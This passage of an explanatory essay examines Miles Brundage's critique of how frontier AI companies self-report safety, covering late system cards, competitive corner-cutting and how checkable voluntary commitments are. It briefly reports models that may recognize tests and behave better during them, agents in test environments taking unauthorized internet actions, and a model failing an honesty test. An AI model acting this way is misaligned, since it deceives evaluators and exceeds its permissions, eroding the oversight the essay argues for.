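# Miles Brundage's criticism of how frontier AI companies report and check their own safety

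## Who Brundage is and why he thinks competition weakens safety

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who worked for more than six years at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and left in October 2024. He now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit he cofounded in 2025 to make outside audits of the leading AI companies effective and universal. The companies that build the most powerful AI systems also test them for danger, decide which results to publish, and write the published account. Brundage thinks outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies' safety claims are true. He also thinks competition gives each company a reason to do less safety work than it otherwise would.

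Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the few companies that build them. When such a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card (also called a model card or safety report), which describes the model's abilities, the safety tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes the work behind these frameworks as setting thresholds for extreme risks, assessing models' capabilities against those risks, and adopting measures to reduce them. A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that a company is not legally required to make.

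A reader who wants to know whether a company followed its framework will turn to the system card, which the company itself wrote. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, observed that customers and governments had to trust what the companies reported, because nobody forced the companies to run safety tests or report the results to a particular standard. Brundage told Kahn that the companies "kind of write their own rules."

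### From OpenAI to outside critic

Brundage helped build the practices he now finds insufficient. He joined OpenAI as a research scientist, became its head of policy research, and finished as senior advisor for AGI readiness, advising the executives and the board. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's stated goal and roughly means a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credited his teams with starting the company's external red teaming program, in which outside specialists look for flaws in a model, and with driving its first several system cards.

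In the same post, Brundage gave three reasons for leaving OpenAI. First, he wanted time for research that he thought would have more effect outside industry, and OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much" for him. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's. Second, he wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. Third, he had already told the executives and the board a good deal about the gaps he saw. He declined to rank these reasons. He also recommended working at OpenAI to most people who had the chance.

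Some readers inferred a harsher message. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, which reported on the resignation and OpenAI's decision to disband the AGI Readiness team, quoted a commenter who concluded that the executives had not been listening. Brundage's farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete reprinted, does not accuse them of this. It does warn that the company had limited time to improve its culture and processes, and that it would make bad decisions if staff gave in to groupthink.

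Brundage's best-known judgment from October 2024 is that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world is not ready either. He used "ready" to mean able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and beneficially. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this judgment. Whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question, he wrote, and would depend on safety culture, how regulation changed companies' incentives, and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He therefore did not predict that the gap in readiness would stay open, though he thought it was large enough to occupy the rest of his career.

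### How suspicion leads to corner-cutting

Brundage's argument about competition takes up only a few sentences of his departure post. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that his complaint was about AI companies in general, as he had said himself.

Brundage's argument begins with a gap between a company's interests and society's. A company pays the full cost of another month of testing, while much of the benefit goes to people who never buy its product. Economists call harm to such bystanders a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of software that assesses the risk posed by people awaiting trial. If the software is biased, the accused suffer, but the institution that bought it may not. Brundage thinks regulation can narrow this gap.

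A company that does take care has trouble proving it. Rivals cannot see its internal tests, and sharing them could expose trade secrets or technical details that someone might misuse. Brundage likens this to arms control, where a country may be unable to prove it is complying without revealing military secrets. Even perfect evidence of a company's current practices would not stop it from changing them later.

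Because no company can prove that it is careful, each assumes that the others are cutting corners to get ahead, and so has less reason to hold back. Cutting corners here means spending less on safety than a company would if it trusted its rivals to be careful. In Brundage's account, this can happen even if every company cares about safety and would prefer the whole industry to be careful. He thinks it affects everything from how companies handle everyday defects, such as biased or made-up answers, to how they prevent catastrophes, and he expects a race between democratic and autocratic countries to make it worse.

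In June 2025, Brundage returned to the question of why a safety claim might not deserve trust. *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* distinguished claims that are mistaken, fraudulent, or too vague for anyone to verify. A company makes a mistaken claim if it runs a weak test in good faith and concludes that its model is harmless. The claim is fraudulent if the company saw a worrying result but reported a reassuring one. "We test our models rigorously" is too vague, because no finding could contradict it. An outsider can expose a mistake by repeating the test with better methods, but exposing fraud takes access to internal records or a willing witness, and nobody can check a vague claim until someone makes it precise.

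From the outside, all three can look the same as an honest and accurate claim, which feeds the suspicion. Brundage wrote that a "cloud of suspicion between competitors" could drive corner-cutting, and added that this was already happening. That last claim is about what the companies actually do, so reasoning about incentives can't establish it.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea was at least five years old when Brundage left OpenAI. Askell and colleagues' 2019 paper, written while all three authors worked there, describes how a "race to the bottom" on safety would happen. Suppose several companies are developing similar systems and each values first place above second. One of them speeds up by spending less on safety, which improves its expected position and worsens everyone else's. The others now have a reason to cut their own safety spending. If they all do, they finish in about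 the same order as if all had been careful, but with more dangerous products.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made older industries pay for more of the harm they cause. Companies in those industries can still race, but the minimum level of safety is higher. Askell and colleagues also distinguish cooperation on safety from collusion, because companies can keep to a shared minimum of care and still compete as hard as they like on everything else.

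The paper's argument assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no such advantage in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and often do better. They present the work as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

A year later Brundage was a lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report on how AI developers can back up their claims. It defined a claim as verifiable if it is falsifiable and people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true. The report made a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust the laws, institutions and technology behind an aircraft maker rather than its publicity about safety. AI developers had published plenty of ethical principles, but many of their claims were too vague to assess with the information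 available. The report aimed to help answer questions such as whether a developer could verify that its competitors would follow good practice "rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". It proposed outside audits, among other measures, and in *The Launch of AVERI* Brundage named it as an early source of the institute's program.

### A worked illustration

A calculation shows what evidence can and cannot do here. Two companies each choose between care and haste, and the table gives one company's payoff. The numbers are invented and are not Brundage's, but Askell and colleagues use the same method.

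| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company is hasty** | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best when both are careful. But a careful company with a hasty rival gets nothing, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability a company assigns to its rival being careful. Care is then worth 4*p* on average, and haste is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Care is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above 2/3.

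A company that thinks there is a 0.5 chance that its rival will be careful will choose haste, because haste is worth 2.5 to it and care is worth 2. Suppose a credible audit of the rival raises that estimate to 0.8. Care is now worth 3.2 and haste 2.8, so the company switches to care, even though the market and the technology are the same as before.

Evidence no longer has this effect if the reward for getting ahead is large enough. If a company that is hasty while its rival is careful earns 5 instead of 3, haste is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from being careful for every possible value of *p*. Even a company certain that its rival will be careful would earn more by being hasty (5) than by being careful (4).

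A penalty for haste can fix this. If the penalty lowers a hasty company's payoff by 1.5, the company gets 3.5 when it alone is hasty and 0.5 when both are, so care becomes the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/2. Below that, haste is still better, so the penalty works only if the company also has some evidence that its rival will be careful. A penalty of more than 2 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did, and the companies would no longer need to trust each other. Somebody would still have to detect the haste, though. A fine of 3 that a regulator imposes half the time has the same average effect as a certain penalty of 1.5.

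This is why Brundage asks for both evidence and incentives, together with standards that define what counts as careful. In the first footnote of the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues likewise concede that being able to verify claims would not be enough on its own, and that governments and standards bodies also need to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Experience in other industries gives this view some support. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of self-regulation, one for nuclear power operators and one for chemical companies. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions.

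The illustration is too pessimistic in that it covers only a single round. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, and the prospect of retaliation or of a lasting reputation gives them a reason to be careful. The illustration also oversimplifies, because care comes in degrees and a company can neglect safety without deciding to, simply by misjudging the danger.

### The case that markets already reward safety

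The standard reply from economics is that carelessness already hurts companies. Customers avoid products they think are unsafe, or pay less for them. Accidents harm reputations, courts award damages, and scandals lead to regulation that the whole industry dislikes. Askell and colleagues present this argument themselves and accept that a company that plans far enough ahead should take these consequences into account.

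Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, goes further and argues that competition has made AI models safer. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, he points to automated auditing tools such as Petri. Petri is an AI agent that tests a model in realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, sabotage and other bad behavior, and a second model scores the result. He says these scores improved markedly during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models grew more capable. He concedes that the trend may not hold for much more powerful systems.

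This is evidence against a crude version of the race to the bottom, in which each generation of models is less safe than the one before. It is less relevant to Brundage's claim, which compares what companies do with what they would do if they trusted each other. Models can become better behaved every year while their makers still underinvest in safety. Rinehart also calls xAI "a different story altogether", and xAI sells into the same market as the others, so any market pressure has not been enough to make every competitor keep up.

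In 2024, Brundage wrote that commercial incentives do encourage safety in some ways, but that it would be irresponsible to assume they will be sufficient, particularly for risks that are ambiguous, novel, diffuse, or unlikely but very large. The 2019 paper helps to explain why these risks are different. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor strategy if the first failure could be catastrophic. When harm is spread thinly over many people, as with a general loss of trust in what they read online, it is hard to hold any one company responsible. Liability is also limited to what a company and its insurers can pay, so a disaster beyond that limit costs the company no more than one that just reaches it.

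The reply is much stronger for some of the harms on Brundage's list than for others. A lawyer whose chatbot invents a court case will notice, complain and perhaps switch to a competitor, so the market is fairly well placed to punish made-up answers, even though Brundage counts them among the areas where companies cut corners. But a model that could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack may cause its paying customers no trouble.

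## Late and thin safety reports, and a dispute over OpenAI's history

A system card is the main way for outsiders to learn whether a new model might help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. Between February and July 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a major product without one. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, all three had promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks.

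| Product | Released | Safety report | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | Gave a journalist some details of its testing |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | Six-page card on April 16, longer report in late June | The first release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | No system card | "Not a frontier model" |
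| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | None at launch, card on August 20 | No reply to reporters; an adviser said xAI had run tests |

### Four releases in 2025

Deep Research is an agent that searches the web and writes up its findings. Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI's card, once it appeared, called the product a frontier model, so OpenAI could hardly have considered it exempt. The delay doesn't mean the product went untested. OpenAI gave some information about its safety testing to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, when asked.

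The Gemini 2.5 Pro case is the best documented. Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On April 2, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025), for *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Anyone could already use the model for free the next day, when, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that there was no model card because Google considered the release experimental.

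Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card that followed "meager". The card lacked key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. Bankston suggested that Google might not have finished its tests, or might be holding back the results until the full release. Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Its stated policy, repeated in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), was to publish one detailed technical report per model family, after general release.

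The longer report came three months after the public first got access. Google took even longer to name an outside tester. The first card mentioned none, and a revision on April 28 referred to "third party external testers" without naming them. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the episode "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind replied that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. Google may well have done the testing before March 25, but for the first few weeks outsiders could not tell whether it had. Brundage thinks this kind of uncertainty leads rivals to cut corners.

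OpenAI's reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 is easier to defend. Companies' 2023 White House pledge covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini, released the same week with a card, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But Kahn and Nolan noted that GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose tests had shown some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would withhold release. Readers could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. Because GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3, the o3 results offered some indirect reassurance about what it could do, but none about how reliably it would refuse a dangerous request.

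xAI disclosed the least. It did not answer questions about whether a card for Grok 4 existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote on X that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but anyone could see that xAI had published nothing. People using Grok 4 soon found that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's founder, before answering political questions. xAI acknowledged the problem and changed the model's instructions.

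Bankston, Marks and journalists made those criticisms, not Brundage. He did comment on another missing system card in 2025, for o3-pro, a version of o3 that used more computing power per question. OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same. Brundage's response appears in the discussion of *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a 2026 forum post about a similar case. He objected that these documents are called system cards because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, "they should just say that". He added that lax processes, corner-cutting and groupthink were becoming more dangerous every day.

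This demand is modest because it would let a company skip tests as long as it admitted skipping them. OpenAI came close to meeting it with its next major model, GPT-5. In that model's card, the company explained that it had not rerun most safety tests on the "pro" version because it considered the standard version's results "strong proxies". The 2026 post complained that the card released with GPT-5.4 Pro again covered only the standard version.

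A shorter testing period would be more direct evidence of corner-cutting than a late document. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair, without saying how long the tests took. Automation could make a short test as thorough as a long one, so an outsider would need to know which tests OpenAI had dropped or shortened, and why, as well as how long the testing took.

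### The argument over GPT-2

Brundage made a much fuller complaint in March 2025 about how OpenAI described its own past. OpenAI's post *How we think about safety and alignment* had presented AGI as arriving gradually. It recommended iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them, and improving the safeguards in response.

The post contrasted this with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI feared misuse, so it released a small version in February 2019, then larger ones in steps, and the full model that November. Many academics thought the fear was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In the 2025 post, OpenAI linked its caution to the idea that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. If it did, OpenAI wrote, safety lessons would come from treating current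 systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2.

Brundage had been closely involved in the discussions about that release. On X, he praised the "bulk" of the post but accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He argued that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step. He added that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution, and denied that any part of the release was based on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

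He worried more about future releases. He thought the passage set up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on them. Without that evidence, a company would "just keep shipping", which he called a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. He wrote that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would ask what it hoped to achieve by disparaging caution "in such a lopsided way". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, and Brundage declined to add anything.

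The public record supports Brundage's account of what OpenAI did in 2019. He and the company remember the reasons differently, and he was defending a decision he had helped to make. His claim that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment also seems a little strong. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model while it studied the smaller versions. Iterative deployment, as OpenAI described it in the 2025 post, does not require a company to hold anything back, and Nolan noted that the post never mentioned releasing a model in stages.

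It is harder to say whether the caution was excessive. GPT-2 looks harmless now, but OpenAI had to decide before it knew that, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that pattern. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was more favorable. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he strongly disagreed with several of OpenAI's assumptions but thought the document was mostly very good.

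Brundage's point about the burden of proof also applies to late system cards. When a company releases a model before its test results, anyone arguing to delay the release has to do so without those results.

### Reporting in late 2026

The leading companies now publish far more. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra. It covers biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and the model's ability to help improve AI. It also has a section on internal deployment, meaning OpenAI's own use of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. OpenAI also reports more on smaller releases, and its *Deployment safety* page lists addenda for updates such as GPT-6.1 Terra.

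Anthropic's system cards have become book-length. The one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, runs to 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Two days later, Anthropic added a list of corrections to the front of the card (*System Card*, 2026). Anthropic says its September card for the next version covers a single model in two configurations, one with extra safeguards for general use. The company also publishes periodic risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been skeptical of them but changed his mind after the August 2026 edition, because it contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic "did not have to disclose".

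Google has published cards for Gemini 4 Argon, dated October 13, 2026, and for dozens of other models, including small ones and robotics systems. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the date Google published or last updated each card, so readers cannot tell from the list whether a card came out with its model. For example, the entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated June 27, 2025, and does not show that the model went three weeks without a card.

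The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, including Trager, assigned the grades. These are the results for five of the companies:

| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
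|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D- |

Each of the top three companies scored highest in information sharing, one of the six categories. The experts thought more highly of what these companies disclosed than of how they tested for danger. Besides system cards, information sharing covers incident reporting, voluntary pledges and positions on regulation. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, so small differences between grades mean little. But the gap between the top three and xAI is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

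Much of the evidence behind the grades came from the companies' own model cards, research papers and survey answers. The experts could judge whether a company had described a sensible test, but they had no general way to confirm that the company had run it as described.

### Why a long report can leave its claims unchecked

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous author used the 2025 system card for Claude 4 Opus to argue that a card can be long and honest but still be weak evidence that a model is safe. The author suggested that if a company had released a deceptive model after wrongly concluding that its safety checks were sufficient, the model's card might look "a whole lot like this document". The author strongly doubted that Claude 4 Opus was such a model, but very little of that doubt came from evidence in the card.

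A calculation with invented numbers shows the problem. A reader thinks a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and that a safe model would pass the company's tests 95 percent of the time. If a dangerous model would pass 80 percent of the time, because it recognizes tests and behaves well during them, a pass lowers the reader's estimate of the danger only to about 8.6 percent. If a dangerous model would pass just 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to about 1.2 percent. More tests with the same weakness would help little, since a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the others.

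OpenAI has conceded much of this. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, it added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the good results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring, and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

Readers also have to trust the company's choice of what to include. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's risk report on the assumption that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Length can make that choice harder to judge. Even Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents in detail, wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that he tried to skip the predictable parts of OpenAI's latest card.

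In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz concluded from an OpenAI employee's remarks that the card for o1, an earlier reasoning model, described a substantially weaker version than the one customers received. That is a serious error for a reader worried about dangerous abilities, because the tests would have understated what the released model could do.

Outsiders can check some claims. Brundage's example was a score on a safety benchmark, which a third party can easily verify. Other claims depend on information that a company can share with only a few people. A customer can test whether GPT-6.2 refuses a dangerous request, but cannot see how the model behaves without its safeguards or how OpenAI's staff use it.

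Special access let SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, find a flaw in GPT-6.2 Astra that an ordinary customer testing the finished product could not have found. SecureBio received versions of the model with some or all of the biological safeguards switched off, as well as versions with full protection. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the separate filters for biological misuse rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, and did worse than earlier OpenAI models in the same situation. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with full protection had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a backup layer.

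SecureBio also published its schedule, which is more concrete than the competing descriptions of OpenAI's testing in 2025. It got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Those 18 days cover one outside group's work on biological risk and do not show how long OpenAI spent on its own tests.

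In a May 2025 Substack post, Brundage called for more attention to companies' overall safety and security practices, not just the properties of individual systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with 47 co-authors, argued for rigorous outside assessment of those practices. Even a perfect system card for GPT-6.2 would not show how well OpenAI protects its models from theft, or what it does with models it never releases.

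## Whether outsiders can check safety frameworks and voluntary commitments

In his May 2025 post *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Brundage argued that most people working on AI policy focused too narrowly on whether a particular product, such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was safe. He wanted them to ask much more often whether OpenAI or Anthropic would cause a catastrophe. He saw this as the next step after researchers' shift from studying models, the trained neural networks, to studying systems, which add filters, tools and limits on who can use them. He still wanted outsiders to examine individual systems, because he doubted that anyone could tell whether a company was following its policy without sometimes digging into the details.

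### Six reasons to assess the company

Security is Brundage's clearest case. In 2025 the best argument that a system was safe was often that it was too weak to do much harm. As systems get stronger, safety depends more on safeguards and on keeping the model away from people who would remove them. How easily a thief could steal a model depends on things that testing the model doesn't reveal, such as how quickly the company patches its software and whether employees can open work accounts on personal phones.

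A review that starts near a launch will also miss models that a company uses only in-house. Brundage's example was a company that keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build the next one. Events in 2026 strengthened this point, since an assessor who waited for a launch would have arrived too late to catch them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that by early September both companies had temporarily halted some training because AI agents in test environments had taken unauthorized actions on the internet.

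Whether a system's output is harmful can depend on who asked for it. A burst of requests for flaws in an open-source program might come from its maintainers, who want to fix them, or from a government agency planning an attack, and the model could give both the same answers. A company can sometimes tell the two apart by investigating the accounts, so Brundage would have assessors ask whether it has a team that does this and how good the team is. He allowed that this might be a question about the platform rather than the company, but testing the model won't answer it.

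He called his next reason "the Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. An AI company with enough at stake could likewise show assessors a safer product than the one its customers get. Brundage thinks people can often trust a company that says it is showing them the real system, but not when the stakes are high and the parties mistrust each other. Assessors then need other evidence, such as whether managers pressed engineers to meet an unrealistic schedule.

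Brundage went too far when he wrote that only an inquiry into the organization could solve this problem. Road tests of ordinary cars helped expose Volkswagen, and an assessor can anonymously buy a chatbot subscription and compare that chatbot with the version the company supplied for testing. This method doesn't work for models the company never sells. A model may also recognize tests without anyone at the company intending it to, and Anthropic conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this ability may grow. Interviews and internal documents can expose a dishonest manager, but they help much less if the managers don't know that the model recognizes tests.

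Brundage also argued that "system" had become too vague a term, while a company is an identifiable legal entity. For example, OpenAI first announced o3 with several sets of results, because its performance depended on how much computing power it used, and then built Deep Research on the same model. The same problem arose in a later dispute over Google's Deep Think, a mode for hard reasoning problems. Google's framework called for evaluations after any material increase in performance. An upgraded version of Deep Think released in February 2026 scored 84.6 percent on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent.

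Gallagher wrote about Google's Deep Think upgrade in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, for the watchdog group the Midas Project. A Google spokesperson told the group that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done more safety tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the group suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Even if outsiders assessed Google as a company, they would still need to know which model Deep Think ran on, because Google's promises apply to particular models.

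One of Brundage's reasons, that policies change more slowly than products, has held up less well than the others. He noted that Anthropic had updated its policy at most four times while launching more systems than that. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025, and another four between February 24 and May 26, 2026. The first of the 2026 versions was a complete rewrite. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework by August 2026, after a model neared the framework's top cybersecurity threshold.

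Revising a policy can make it stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing certain kinds of training. But a company can also leave a policy unchanged for a long time and then revise it just as it is about to become a constraint. An assessor with few staff may still do better to study one policy than a dozen products, provided they know which version applied on the day of each decision.

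### What makes a commitment checkable

Brundage wanted assessors to spend more time checking whether companies follow their stated policies. To do that, they need policies precise enough to show when a company has broken them. An outsider can check a commitment if it has a defined trigger, an action the company must then take, a deadline, and evidence the outsider can see.

In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Because the reports are public, outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets the six-month deadline by counting the days between them. Anthropic published one in February 2026 and another in August.

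The same section of the policy also promised that if Anthropic determined that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, it would publish a discussion of them within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that judgment, which it does in private. Suppose employees begin using such a model on March 1, the company decides on April 20 that it poses significant extra risks, and it publishes its discussion on May 15. Anthropic has met its deadline even though it published 75 days after employees started using the model, and an outsider sees only the publication date. Anthropic revised its approach to these updates in May 2026.

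### The White House and Seoul commitments

The first large set of promises to a government had few of these features. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined in 2024. They agreed to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward people who report flaws, help users identify AI-generated content, report publicly on capabilities and safety, study risks to society, and apply AI to major problems such as disease.

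In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53.3 percent, or 16 points out of 30. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7, and Apple came last with 13.3.

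A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The scores therefore do not show that the companies broke nearly half their promises. Points do not prove good conduct either. Many companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produced any. Meta earned a point on child protection for its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Because the study measures how much outsiders could see, it gives stronger support to Brundage's claim that they cannot tell what companies do than to any claim that companies cheat.

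Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9 percent in one place, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.) Some of these companies do little model development, and publishing the details of a defense can weaken it. Public documents may therefore never be enough to establish how well a company protects its weights, and this is one of the areas where Brundage most wants someone to examine the company's internal practices.

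At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to set risk thresholds, specify what they would do if a model crossed one, and keep to what they had written. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists. xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version that August, six months after its own deadline. But companies and critics can disagree even about when a promised document is due, as they did over the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

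xAI's August framework included an unusually checkable rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. Gallagher reports that xAI considered the threshold inapplicable because the model was designed for coding. She thinks the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a coding agent. Because xAI had committed itself to a number, critics could spot the problem quickly, but they had no power to stop the release.

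### Promises that depend on rivals

Some commitments depend on what other companies do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

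An outsider could easily see the public acknowledgment, but would need detailed knowledge of both companies' models and safeguards to check the other conditions. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mostly harsh review, still welcomed the clause. Its author did not trust OpenAI to stay safer than its rival, but thought a promise to announce the change and share supporting evidence was better than nothing. The promise might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

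Williams and colleagues are more worried. They found that at least six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk of a model relative to competitors' models. To apply such a clause properly, a company has to work out how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and whether weakening its own safeguards would add to the total danger. Each step is hard. For example, a rival may keep some of its safeguards secret, so a company could underestimate them and relax its own for no good reason. The suspicion that Brundage blames for corner-cutting could then influence safety decisions through formal company policy.

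The reasoning also works better for some harms than for others. If one chatbot already gives dangerous health advice, a second that does the same will hurt more people, because it has users of its own. But as long as OpenAI keeps to its fourth condition, its safeguards cannot fall to the level of its least careful rival's, though they could fall most of the way.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

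A commitment with a visible trigger can still be hard to check if its wording is unclear. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and applied its "High" rating for cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level, but was activating the associated safeguards anyway.

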